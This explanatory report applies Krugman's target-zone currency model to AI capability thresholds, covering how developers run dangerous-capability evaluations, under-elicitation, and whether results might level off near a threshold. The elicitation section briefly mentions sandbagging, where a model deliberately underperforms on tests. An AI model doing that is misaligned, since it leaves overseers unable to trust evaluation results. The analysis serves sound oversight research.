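# Do AI capability thresholds slow progress near the threshold? Krugman's target-zone model applied to safety evaluations

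## What capability thresholds, evaluations and currency bands are

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for a pause or stronger safeguards. Several developers of the most advanced AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish such thresholds in advance. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the promise behind them an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary.

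Because the developer publishes the threshold beforehand, its staff, investors and competitors can anticipate it. Similarly, a central bank may announce limits within which it will hold the price of its currency. In the late 1980s the economist Paul Krugman showed that when traders expect the bank to defend these limits, the price can steady well before the bank acts. An announced AI threshold might also change what people do as a model approaches it. This report uses "damping" for such an effect, meaning a slowing or steadying near a threshold caused by the expectation of what crossing it would trigger.

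### Two examples of a threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which surveyed 166 experts, defined a threshold as a predefined point above which people deem additional safeguards necessary. They kept "red line" for abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and they treated limits on the computing power used in training separately. They warned that "capability threshold" has no universally accepted definition, since some practitioners use it for the ability alone and others for the ability together with the safeguards it calls for. Here it means the level of ability, and crossing it triggers the safeguards.

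Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a typical threshold for biology. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may use the models without those filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against model theft.

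The same policy has a threshold for automating AI research, which a model or a company can reach in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. If the usual year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing (three times as much hardware, used three times as efficiently), a doubled year would bring roughly an 81-fold gain. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

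The biology threshold concerns what a stranger could do with a model, while the acceleration route concerns how fast the developer is moving. The acceleration route applies if Anthropic observes the doubling "or expect[s]" it, so a forecast can be enough. Other developers watch much the same areas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI.

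### How a threshold becomes a set of tests

Nobody can directly check whether a model would help an amateur build a weapon, so developers use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do in some domain. They then use the results to argue that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, describes the usual procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Specialists begin with threat modelling, working out how an attack might unfold and where an attacker would get stuck. The least demanding test then compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer may stop there. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers look at particular bottlenecks. For example, if experts think that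 a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. In the most demanding test, novices attempt a simulation of a large part of the attack using harmless stand-ins, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed. Developers often run these tests in parallel, and the tests overlap in practice.

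Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, shows the kinds of results these evaluations produce. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that could get past screening by DNA synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, and the threshold for even low concern was all ten. Anthropic doubts that this test tracks real biological success and intends to retire it. Biology experts who worked with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median rating was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, one gave it a 0 and two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

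The threshold concerns what people with modest training could do in the world, and these scores are only indirect evidence of that. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed the threshold, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. The final decision therefore takes considerable judgement, even after all the tests are done.

The decision about AI research depends even more on judgement. Recent Anthropic models had beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated research tasks, so Anthropic no longer relied much on those tasks and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff, who had used the model in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them, and on measures of how fast the company was progressing, many of which it keeps confidential. On that basis, it decided in September that the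 model had not crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky had anticipated this difficulty. Easy tests are reassuring as long as models fail them, because a model that cannot answer questions about pathogens surely cannot coach someone through making one. Once models pass, the tests no longer show clearly whether the models are dangerous. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon. Tests that are easier to run could then check for abilities that the hard test requires. A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test could settle the question, so Karnofsky thought developers should act as if the model probably had it.

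### Elicitation, and what a failed test shows

A language model's performance depends on how it is tested. The same model may fail a programming task when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can run its code, look at the errors and try again. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test, through tools, prompting, training or more computing power. Under-elicitation is testing that measures a model's ability as lower than it really is.

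*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, cites work by the testing organisation METR in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did. The audit concludes that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation.

A model may score low because the program that runs it cuts off part of the instructions, or because it submits its answer unchecked with most of its allotted computing unused. Safety training can also lower scores, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will refuse many biology tests as well, and refusals count as failures. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, an earlier snapshot without the safeguards that make the model refuse. Even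 that version sometimes refused, and Anthropic suspected that its scientific judgement was also somewhat worse than the finished model's, which slightly lowered the company's confidence in its own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging.

Test results are therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model completes a hard task without relying on a memorised solution, it can do that task. If it fails, the testers know only that they did not find the ability with the tools, time and effort they had. The model may lack the ability, or a better prompt may reveal it later.

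How much we can learn from a failure therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, and outside testers often work under tight limits. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and tested capabilities with five tasks. It also stated that it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold. Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) had given 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR reported that it could not establish an upper bound from these tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it drew on other evidence for that opinion, including past trends and information from Anthropic.

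Developers can word their verdicts to allow for this. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level above "high" in its framework. "We cannot rule it out" and "we have not found it" can describe the same test results, but they differ in whether the developer has to prove that the capability is absent or that it is present. A developer that waits for proof that a capability is present will declare a threshold crossed later than one that acts on doubt.

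### Exchange rates, intervention and target zones

An exchange rate is the price of one country's currency in terms of another's. If the price of a US dollar rises from 100 units of a local currency to 105, the local currency has lost value against the dollar. Under a floating rate, buyers and sellers set the price, and it changes constantly. Under a fixed rate, the government or central bank (the public institution that issues the currency) commits to keeping the price at a single value.

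A central bank intervenes when it acts to move the price or stop it from moving. To support its own currency, the bank can sell dollars from its reserves for local money. More dollars are then on offer and less local money is in circulation, so the dollar gets cheaper. To weaken its currency, the bank does the reverse. Support is harder to keep up because the bank's stock of dollars is finite.

A target zone is a band within which a central bank promises to keep an exchange rate, so it falls between a floating rate and a fixed one. For example, the bank might promise to keep the price of a dollar between 95 and 105 units of local currency. Within those limits, called the edges of the band, it can leave the market alone. At 105 it sells dollars, and at 95 it buys them.

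*Target Zones and Exchange Rate Dynamics* (Krugman, 1988) shows that if traders look ahead, the expected defence of such a band steadies the exchange rate even before it reaches an edge. The paper calls it the naive view that the rate floats freely inside the band and becomes fixed at the edge. AI thresholds are similar in that a developer, like a central bank, names a limit in advance and says what it will do there, so other people and the developer's own staff can plan around it.

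### Real, elicited and reported ability

Unlike an exchange rate, which is a public price, a model's capability cannot simply be looked up. Outsiders see only what the developer or an outside tester publishes, based on tests that measure only some of what the model can do. If published results levelled off just under a threshold, outsiders could not tell from that alone whether the models had stopped improving, the testing had become less thorough, or the developer was disclosing less of what it found.

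A model's real ability is the best performance that a determined person could plausibly get from it, with good tools, further training and plenty of computing. "Plausibly" is somewhat vague, since a hostile government could put more into the attempt than a lone amateur. Damping of real ability would mean that the models themselves improve more slowly near the threshold. A developer that expects a pause or expensive safeguards might postpone a training run, or steer training away from the ability that the threshold covers. Or it might continue at full speed and deal with the threshold when it gets there.

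Elicited ability is the ability testers draw out of a model. It depends on their choices about tools, the number of attempts, and when to stop, most of which don't appear in the final score. The question here is whether testers, or the managers who set their budgets, try less hard once a result is near the threshold, so that measured ability flattens while real ability keeps rising. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. This complicates the question, because elicited ability can fall behind real ability even when nobody has a motive to let it.

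Reported ability is what the developer tells the public, including whether it says the model has crossed the threshold. It can be higher than what the tests established, as when Anthropic treats a model as dangerous in biology without being sure that it is. It can also be lower than an informed outsider's estimate. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had as of July 15, 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

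Published evidence is also incomplete. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. A company could have that reason at any distance from a threshold, so the redactions alone are not evidence of damping. But Schuett and colleagues noted that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold, and the experts they surveyed saw conflicts of interest as a problem. For reported ability, then, the question is whether the expected burden of crossing a threshold changes which results a developer publishes and how it interprets the doubtful ones.

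## How a credible band calms an exchange rate in Krugman's model

Krugman's algebra shows which conditions let a promise take effect before anyone has to act on it. An AI threshold would need the same conditions, or substitutes for them, to have a similar effect.

Krugman's band has an upper and a lower edge, but a single ceiling makes the algebra easier and is closer to an AI threshold, which developers approach from below. Suppose a central bank promises that a dollar will never cost more than 105 units of local currency, and sets no lower limit.

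### What sets the exchange rate

Economists usually work with the logarithm of an exchange rate, because a change of 0.01 then means roughly 1 percent at any level. If s is the logarithm of the dollar's price, the model starts from this equation:

s = v + γ E[ds]/dt

Here v is the fundamental, the underlying economic forces that would set the exchange rate if nobody expected it to change. E[ds]/dt is the yearly rate at which traders expect s to change, and γ measures how strongly that expectation affects today's price. If γ is 2 and traders expect the dollar to rise by 1 percent a year, the dollar costs 2 percent more today than it would based on the fundamental alone. Expectations affect today's price because people sell a currency now if they expect it to lose value.

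Froot and Obstfeld (1989), in *Exchange Rate Dynamics under Stochastic Regime Shifts*, also write this relation as a forecast, in which today's rate is a weighted average of the fundamental's expected future values. Nearer dates have more weight, and with γ = 2 the weights shrink by about 40 percent a year. A change in what traders expect of the fundamental over the next few years therefore changes the rate now. If γ were zero, expected future values would have no weight, and the rate would float freely until it hit the edge.

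In the model, the fundamental follows a random walk, so in each short interval it is equally likely to rise or fall, whatever it did before. Its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its change over a year. The best forecast of its future value is its current value, so under a free float nobody expects the exchange rate to change, and s = v.

The bank's promise changes the forecast. Froot and Obstfeld include the money supply in the fundamental, v, so the bank can change v directly. It does nothing until v reaches some level v̄, then sells just enough dollars for local money to cancel any further rise. It lets v fall back whenever other forces pull it down. Froot and Obstfeld specify this rule because if traders know the ceiling but not what the bank will do to the money supply, the market could settle at more than one rate.

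In Krugman's model, everyone knows exactly where the band's edges are. In the basic version, traders are also certain that the bank will defend them, and the bank stays out of the market until the rate reaches an edge. *The Linkage between Speculative Attack and Target Zone Models of Exchange Rates* (Flood and Garber, 1989) treats "soft zones", whose edges traders can only guess at, as an extension of the model.

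### Why the rate falls below the fundamental

When the fundamental is close to the point where the bank would intervene, it is still equally likely to rise or fall. If it falls, the dollar falls too, but if it rises, the bank may soon step in, so the dollar can't gain as much. Traders therefore expect the dollar to fall a little on average and pay less for it today, which puts the rate below the fundamental even before the bank has sold any dollars.

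How far below depends on the relation between the two, which we can write as a curve, s = g(v). Krugman looks for a curve that is consistent with itself: if traders believe that it describes the market, their trading has to reproduce it. When the fundamental is a random walk without a trend, a standard rule of probability theory called Itô's lemma gives the expected change in the rate:

E[ds]/dt = (σ²/2) g″(v)

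The term g″(v) is the curvature of g. If g were a straight line, equal rises and falls in the fundamental v would move the rate by equal amounts, which would cancel on average. Where the curve flattens as v rises, a rise in v raises the rate less than an equal fall lowers it, so the expected change in the rate is negative. Larger moves in v increase this imbalance, which is why σ² appears.

Putting this into the first equation gives

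g(v) = v + (γσ²/2) g″(v)

So the gap between the rate and the fundamental has to be proportional to its own curvature. Exponential functions have this property, and the general solution is

g(v) = v + A e^(ρv) + B e^(−ρv), where ρ = √(2/(γσ²))

When the fundamental is far below the ceiling, the ceiling hardly matters and the rate should be almost equal to v. The last term would become enormous there, so we drop it by setting B to zero. The constant A must be negative, since the rate lies below the fundamental, and we need one more condition to find its size.

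### Smooth pasting

The missing condition is smooth pasting. Exactly at the edge of a credible band, the exchange rate stops responding to the fundamental, so g′(v̄) = 0 and the curve is flat where it meets the ceiling.

The rate can't climb at an angle until the bank steps in and then stop abruptly. Froot and Obstfeld explain that traders at the edge of the band would then face a one-sided bet. The fundamental can only fall from there, because the bank cancels any rise. If the curve still sloped upward at that point, holders of dollars could lose but not gain.

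The expected loss would also be very large relative to the time over which it occurred. If the fundamental had σ = 0.1 and the curve hit the ceiling with a slope of 0.5, the average loss over one trading day would be about 0.16 percent, or roughly 40 percent a year. Over one hour, the annual rate would be about 190 percent, and it grows without limit as the interval shrinks, because the typical random move shrinks more slowly than the interval. Traders would therefore sell dollars at the ceiling, and the price would drop below it, so that point could not have been the edge. This contradiction is avoided only if the curve's slope is zero at the ceiling.

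Flood and Garber reach the same condition by considering a bank that intervenes in large steps. The bank waits until the fundamental reaches a trigger level, then pushes it well back down. If traders expected the exchange rate to jump at that moment, they could profit at an infinite rate, so they would trade until no jump remained. The rate must therefore be the same just before and just after the intervention, even though the fundamental is very different. A smooth curve with the same height at two points has a peak between them. As the steps get smaller, the two points move together until they meet at the peak, where the slope is zero.

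Both arguments rely mainly on the absence of arbitrage, which means that traders have already taken any sure profit. The same reasoning appears in the theory of options, and Krugman notes the similarity of the mathematics in the abstract of the version he published in 1991. One can think of a dollar under a ceiling as an ordinary dollar minus the right to any gains above the ceiling. That right is worth little when the ceiling is far away and more as it gets closer, so the price of the capped dollar falls further behind that of the ordinary dollar.

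With smooth pasting, A = −(1/ρ) e^(−ρv̄), and the solution for one upper edge is

s = v − (1/ρ) e^(−ρ(v̄ − v))

The second term is the discount due to the expected defence. At the point of intervention it equals 1/ρ, so v̄ lies 1/ρ above the ceiling. Under a free float the dollar would reach 105 as soon as the fundamental did, but with a credible promise the fundamental can rise 1/ρ past that level before the bank has to intervene.

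### A worked example and the honeymoon effect

Let σ = 0.1, so that the fundamental typically moves by about 10 percent in a year, and let γ = 2. Then γσ² = 0.02, and ρ = √(2/0.02) = 10. The bank first has to act when the fundamental is 0.10 (about 10 percent) above the ceiling.

The slope of the curve, which is the response of the rate to a small change in the fundamental, is

g′(v) = 1 − e^(−ρ(v̄ − v))

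Under a free float, the slope would be 1. The table gives the slope at several distances, along with the rate's volatility (σ times the slope) and drift (its expected rate of change).

| Fundamental's distance from the point of intervention | Rate's distance from the ceiling | Slope | Volatility of the rate, per year | Drift of the rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.205 | 0.95 | 0.095 | −0.002 |
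| 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.63 | 0.063 | −0.018 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.018 | −0.041 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.050 |

At a distance of 0.30 the ceiling makes little difference, and a 1 percent rise in the fundamental raises the dollar by 0.95 percent. At 0.10 the fundamental has just reached the level of the ceiling, so the dollar would cost 105 in a free float. It is 3.7 percent cheaper than that, entirely because traders expect the bank to act later. At 0.02 the dollar rises less than half as much as the fundamental.

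The row for 0.10 also shows the curvature. From there, a rise of 0.05 in the fundamental raises the rate by about 2.6 percent, while a fall of 0.05 lowers it by about 3.6 percent. The average of the two is a fall of roughly half a percent, and the discount in the dollar's price reflects expected falls of this kind.

The quantity 1/ρ, which equals σ√(γ/2), measures how far from the point of intervention the promise has much effect. It increases with σ, so the calming starts farther from that point when the fundamental is more volatile, because the ceiling is then more likely to matter within the few years that traders care about. A higher γ has a similar effect because traders then give more weight to expected changes.

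Krugman (1987), in *Trigger Strategies and Price Dynamics in Equity and Foreign Exchange Markets*, used the term "target zone honeymoon" for the period in which expected intervention alone calms an exchange rate inside a band. This calming is the honeymoon effect. His example used a more volatile fundamental (σ = 0.2), a γ of about 4, and a band reaching 10 percent either side of the centre. Without the band, the rate had an even chance of moving outside those limits within about 10 weeks. With a fully credible band, the bank had an even chance of not needing to intervene for more than two years. It first had to intervene when the fundamental was 34 percent from the centre, rather than 10 percent.

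The one-edge formula would put that point at 38 percent, which is too high because each edge of a two-edged band slightly weakens the effect of the other. Near the top, traders still give some weight to the support that the bank would provide at the bottom. Krugman's 1988 paper gives 1/ρ as the widening for both one and two edges, but this is exact only for one.

Krugman noted that a honeymoon appeals to politicians because they get stability immediately and face the consequences later, if at all. He suspected that in 1987 markets had overestimated governments' willingness to act. *The Operation and Collapse of Fixed Exchange Rate Regimes*, a review of the research that followed, lists the honeymoon effect as one of the model's two main results. The other is that a band with two edges produces an S-shaped curve with smooth pasting at both ends. The review also reports that data had overwhelmingly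 rejected almost all of the model's empirical implications. The example therefore shows what the assumptions imply, and real currencies may behave quite differently.

### What the promise damps

The promise damps the exchange rate. Until the bank intervenes, the fundamental keeps its full volatility. In the example, it moves by about 10 percent a year whether it is 0.30 or 0.02 from the point of intervention, and it is as likely to rise as to fall. In this model, traders' expectations affect only the exchange rate, because traders set it while looking ahead.

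So if the real ability of models is the counterpart of the fundamental, Krugman's result gives no reason to expect that ability to grow more slowly before a threshold. The counterpart of the exchange rate has to be something people choose today partly based on what they expect later, such as a training budget or what to publish. That choice also has to respond quite strongly to expectations, because there is almost no damping when γ is close to zero.

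The volatility of the rate falls in a particular way. Near the edge, the curve looks like the top of a parabola, and the rate's distance from the ceiling is proportional to the square of the fundamental's distance from v̄. The slope is proportional to the fundamental's distance itself. Putting these together, the volatility of the rate is approximately

σ √(2ρ(s̄ − s))

where s̄ is the ceiling. So volatility falls with the square root of the rate's distance to the edge. If that distance shrinks to a quarter, the volatility roughly halves. In the worked example the rate's volatility is about 3.8 percent a year when the dollar is 1 percent below the ceiling, and about 2.1 percent when it is a quarter of a percent below.

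Lera and Sornette (2015), in *Currency target zone modeling*, derived this rule to test the model with the exchange rate alone, since nobody can observe the fundamental directly. Hui, Lo and Chau (2017), in *Can Exchange Rate Dynamics in Krugman's Target-zone Model be Directly Tested?*, obtained the same square-root form and applied it to the whole band. The simple rule is less accurate further from the edge. In the worked example, it overstates volatility by about a third when the rate is 3.7 percent from the ceiling.

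The drift behaves differently. As the table shows, it grows as the rate gets closer to the edge, and very near the edge it settles at an almost constant value:

σ/√(2γ), pointing inward

With σ = 0.1 and γ = 2, this is 0.05, so at the ceiling traders expect the dollar to fall at a rate of 5 percent a year. That is small compared with the one-sided bet that smooth pasting rules out, but it can't be zero in the model, because the expected fall is the only thing holding the exchange rate below the fundamental. Multiplying 0.05 by γ gives the discount of 0.10.

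Using prices taken every ten seconds while Switzerland's central bank was holding the franc to a limit against the euro, Lera and Sornette found a drift close to zero at every distance from the limit. They explain this by the absence of arbitrage. If the rate had a clear, predictable drift, traders could profit from it with near certainty, and their trading would remove it.

This explanation is reasonable for a large drift, but a small one need not offer a free profit. In Froot and Obstfeld's version of the model, the expected change in the exchange rate equals the difference between the two countries' interest rates, apart from a premium for risk. If traders expect the dollar to fall by 5 percent a year, local interest rates will be about 5 points lower than American ones. Someone who sells dollars to profit from the fall then loses in interest what they gain on the exchange rate. Arbitrage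 rules out a jump everyone can foresee, because no ordinary interest rate could compensate for it. Lera and Sornette also thought their data fitted a small constant drift of the kind the model predicts, although the error on their estimate was more than half the estimate itself.

*Can one hear the shape of a target zone?* (2020) notes that with perfect credibility and two edges, the rate is near one edge or the other most of the time. This happens because the curve is flat near the edges. In the worked example, the last 0.10 of the fundamental's range corresponds to only the last 0.037 of the rate's. The fundamental can stay in that region for a long time, moving up and down, while anyone watching only the rate sees it just under the ceiling and can tell little about where the fundamental is.

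### When the fundamental pushes steadily toward the edge

So far the fundamental has had no trend. AI ability has mostly gone up, so a better match for it is a fundamental that rises at an average rate of μ a year, with random movements around that trend. Froot and Obstfeld solved this version too.

Because of the trend, traders expect the exchange rate to rise even without a band, so the rate under a free float is v + γμ. If μ = 0.10 and γ = 2, traders pay about 20 percent more for the dollar than the fundamental alone would justify, because they expect it to keep rising by 10 percent a year.

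With a trend, Itô's lemma adds a term to the expected change in the rate, and the equation for the curve becomes

g(v) = v + γμ g′(v) + (γσ²/2) g″(v)

The solution still contains an exponential, but ρ gives way to a smaller number, λ, which is the positive root of a quadratic equation:

(γσ²/2)λ² + γμλ − 1 = 0

Smooth pasting applies exactly as before, and the rate under one upper edge is

s = v + γμ − (1/λ) e^(−λ(v̄ − v))

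With μ = 0 we get λ = ρ and the earlier solution. With σ = 0.1, γ = 2 and μ = 0.10, λ is about 4.1. At distances of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 from the point of intervention, the slope is 0.71, 0.34 and 0.08, compared with 0.95, 0.63 and 0.18 without the trend. The trend makes the damping start further out and strengthens it at each distance. Traders had been counting on years of further growth, and the bank's promise cancels all the growth beyond v̄, so the promise lowers the price by much more than it would without the trend.

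The path of the rate also changes. Far below the ceiling, the rate rises at nearly the same 10 percent a year as the fundamental. Its expected growth slows to 6.5 percent a year at a distance of 0.30 from the ceiling and 2 percent at 0.10, and turns negative only within about 0.045. At the ceiling, traders expect the dollar to fall at about 2 percent a year, compared with 5 percent in the case without a trend. The fundamental keeps rising at 10 percent a year throughout, but someone who could see only the rate would see its growth level off below an announced limit.

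However, a trend toward the point of intervention shortens the honeymoon. Without a trend, a fundamental that starts 0.30 below that point has an even chance of staying below it for almost 20 years, and the bank may never have to prove that it will defend the band. With a trend of 10 percent a year, the fundamental reaches that point in three years on average.

After that, the fundamental keeps returning to the point of intervention, and the bank has to cancel growth of 10 percent a year on average for as long as the trend continues. If it does, the fundamental spends about 86 percent of its time within 0.10 of that point, where the rate is less than 2 percent below the ceiling. Lera and Sornette think that sustained pressure of this sort is why the Swiss case fitted Krugman's model when most earlier bands had not. But the formulas they fitted assume no trend, and a trend reduces the inward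 drift at the edge, which may partly explain why they measured so little of it.

Defending a ceiling against steady upward pressure uses up the bank's dollar reserves. Krugman and Rotemberg, in *Target Zones with Limited Reserves*, show that smooth pasting is a special case that holds only when the reserves are large enough. When they are limited, speculators may attack the currency, as they can when a bank tries to hold a fixed rate. The assumption that everyone believes the bank's promise therefore matters much more when the fundamental has a trend. A bank can often go years without a test when there is no trend, but if the fundamental is rising, it will be tested fairly soon and repeatedly. Traders who know this will ask from the beginning how long the bank can afford to defend the band.

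## Uncertain edges, doubted commitments and the record of real currency bands

Krugman dealt briefly with traders' doubts at the end of the 1988 paper. Suppose traders think the bank will defend its ceiling with probability φ (its credibility) and will otherwise let the dollar float. Nobody learns which it will do until the dollar first reaches the ceiling of 105. Traders believe the bank completely from then on if it defends the ceiling, and the band ends if it doesn't.

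### A promise that traders partly believe

Let v̂ be the level of the fundamental at which the exchange rate first reaches the ceiling, s̄. If the bank passes the test, the rate moves to g(v̂), its value on the full-credibility curve. If the bank gives way, the rate moves to its free-float value, v̂. Traders know that one of these is about to happen, but as before they can't expect a jump on average, so the two possible jumps have to cancel:

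s̄ = φ g(v̂) + (1 − φ) v̂

We can solve this with the one-edge formula for g. Let x be the distance by which the fundamental has passed the ceiling when the test comes, so x = v̂ − s̄. Then

ρx = φ e^(ρx − 1)

The smaller solution applies because the rate reaches it first. With φ = 1 it gives x = 1/ρ, the full honeymoon effect, and with φ = 0 it gives x = 0, a free float. Before the test, the rate lies below the fundamental by x e^(−ρ(v̂ − v)), and its slope at the ceiling is 1 − ρx. Smooth pasting therefore fails whenever there is any doubt about the bank's commitment.

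The table uses the numbers from the earlier worked example, in which ρ is 10.

| Credibility, φ | Fundamental's distance above the ceiling at the test | Slope at the ceiling | Dollar's rise if the bank gives way | Dollar's fall if the bank defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.77 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.58 | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.061 | 0.39 | 6.1% | 0.7% |
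| 0.99 | 0.086 | 0.14 | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | does not arise | 0 |

Even small doubts weaken damping considerably. A bank with even odds of defending its ceiling gets less than a quarter of the full honeymoon effect, and one with 90 percent credibility gets about 60 percent. Doubt reduces the weight that traders give to a defence. It also raises the exchange rate, so the test comes sooner, when even a fully trusted promise would lower the rate by less.

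The dollar always jumps at the test, and the jump after a failed defence is larger when traders trusted the bank more. The dollar rises by only 2.3 percent at 50 percent credibility, because traders had already allowed for failure, but by 8.6 percent at 99 percent credibility. So when the market is calm before the test, a shock is rare but large.

An upward trend in the fundamental makes the shock even larger. If the trend is 10 percent a year, as before, the same equation holds, except that λ (about 4.1) replaces ρ and x becomes the gap between the free-float price and the ceiling. At 90 percent credibility, the jump after a failed defence grows from 6 percent to nearly 15 percent.

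Krugman assumes that one successful defence removes all doubt about a central bank's commitment. This is too optimistic for a bank under steady pressure, since traders who have seen it pass nine tests may still reasonably doubt that it will pass a tenth. An AI developer whose models keep improving would face similar doubts.

### Edges that traders have to guess

Traders may trust a central bank to intervene without knowing at what exchange rate it will do so. *Informal One-Sided Target Zone Model and the Swiss Franc* (Chen, Funke and Moessner, 2018) models this kind of soft edge. The model was meant for Switzerland after January 2015, when the central bank no longer had an official limit but probably kept buying euros to hold the franc down. Data on bank deposits and reserves suggested that it bought them when a euro cost between about 1.04 and 1.10 francs. But the same data were also consistent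 with the bank resisting a stronger franc at every level, so even in hindsight economists could not tell where the edge was, or whether there was one.

In the model, traders' beliefs about the intervention point are normally distributed with standard deviation ς. Chen and colleagues average the conditions at the edge over these beliefs and find that the gap between the rate and the fundamental keeps its shape but is multiplied by e^(−ρ²ς²/2). With ρ = 10, a standard deviation of 0.05 shrinks the gap by 12 percent, and one of 0.10 shrinks it by 39 percent. The honeymoon effect is therefore weaker than with a hard edge, and the exchange rate is more volatile and moves over a wider range.

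Part of this result depends on where the averaging is done. In the forecast form of the basic model, today's rate is a weighted average of expected future fundamentals. If the bank has a definite intervention point that traders don't know, their forecast should be the average of their forecasts for each possible point. An edge's effect grows exponentially as it gets closer, so the nearer possibilities add more to the average effect than the distant ones take away. Far from the edge, uncertainty would then make the gap larger, by 13 percent when ς is 0.05. As the fundamental rose past some of the possible edges without intervention, traders would rule those out and the rate would catch up, then drop suddenly when the bank did step in.

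On either approach, the rate still moves with the fundamental close to a soft edge, so we shouldn't expect the complete calm that smooth pasting gives. It is less clear whether a soft edge also weakens the calming effect further from the edge. This matters for AI thresholds worded like Anthropic's, which depend on whether a model can "significantly help" an amateur. Vague wording might make people cautious earlier or less cautious throughout.

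Chen and colleagues also let traders switch between two beliefs about where the floor is. The possibility of a switch affects the rate even before one happens. When traders do switch, the rate jumps, even if the bank has done nothing. The rate is still steadier than in a free float, but the switching adds volatility that a hard edge would not.

They conclude that a central bank should usually state its intentions clearly, but they note that an announced rule gives speculators something to coordinate on. Mexico introduced a transparent, rule-based intervention system in December 2014 and dropped it in February 2016, partly because traders seemed to be speculating against the rule.

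Bartolini and Prati use "soft" differently in *Soft Exchange Rate Bands and Speculative Attacks*. In their model everyone knows the limits and the rule, but the bank applies the limits to a moving average of past and present exchange rates. Suppose the limit is 3 percent above the centre and today's rate has a weight of one quarter in the average. If the average has been at the centre, today's rate can go 12 percent above the centre before the bank has to act. If the average is already at the limit, today's rate can't exceed the limit.

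This rule also weakens the honeymoon effect, since traders know the bank is less likely to act at once when the rate nears the edge. But the bank can wait for temporary pressure to pass and spend fewer reserves. When Bartolini and Prati fitted the model to French and Spanish data, a rule that looked back three months on average made a band last more than four times as long before a speculative attack ended it. The rate still spent about 75 percent of its time inside the band.

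They proposed this to explain a sudden calm in European currency markets. Speculators attacked the European system of currency bands at least two dozen times between August 1992 and July 1993. In August 1993 governments widened most of the bands from 2.25 to 15 percent either side of the centre, after which speculators threatened the system only a couple of times, even though central banks kept intervening near the old limits. But the benefit depends on pressures that reverse themselves. In the fitted model, half of a typical shock disappeared within two to two and a half months. Under a steady trend, the average soon catches up with the rate, and the rule gives the bank little extra room. AI ability has mostly risen without falling back, so averaging over several tests or models would mainly delay the crossing of a threshold.

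### When traders expect the band to move

A central bank under pressure can also move the band instead of defending it, which is called realignment. Bertola and Caballero showed in *Target Zones and Realignments* that if traders think realignment is likely enough, a band makes the exchange rate more volatile than it would be under a free float.

In their simplest model, the fundamental moves freely within a range around a centre. Suppose this range reaches 0.10 either side. At the upper edge, the bank makes one of two abrupt moves. It may defend the band by pulling the fundamental back to the centre. Or, with probability p, it may declare a new band just above the old one and let the fundamental jump to the new centre, which is 0.20 above the old. At the centre of a band the rate equals the fundamental, because the pressures from the two sides balance. Traders again cannot expect a jump on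 average, so at the upper edge the rate must be

p × 0.20 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.20p

above the old centre. In a free float it would be 0.10 above. If p is 0.1, the rate at the edge is only 0.02, so the band is calming the market. If p is 0.5, the band has no effect. If p is 0.9, the rate is 0.18, and traders are paying much more for the dollar than the fundamental justifies, because they expect the bank to let it rise further.

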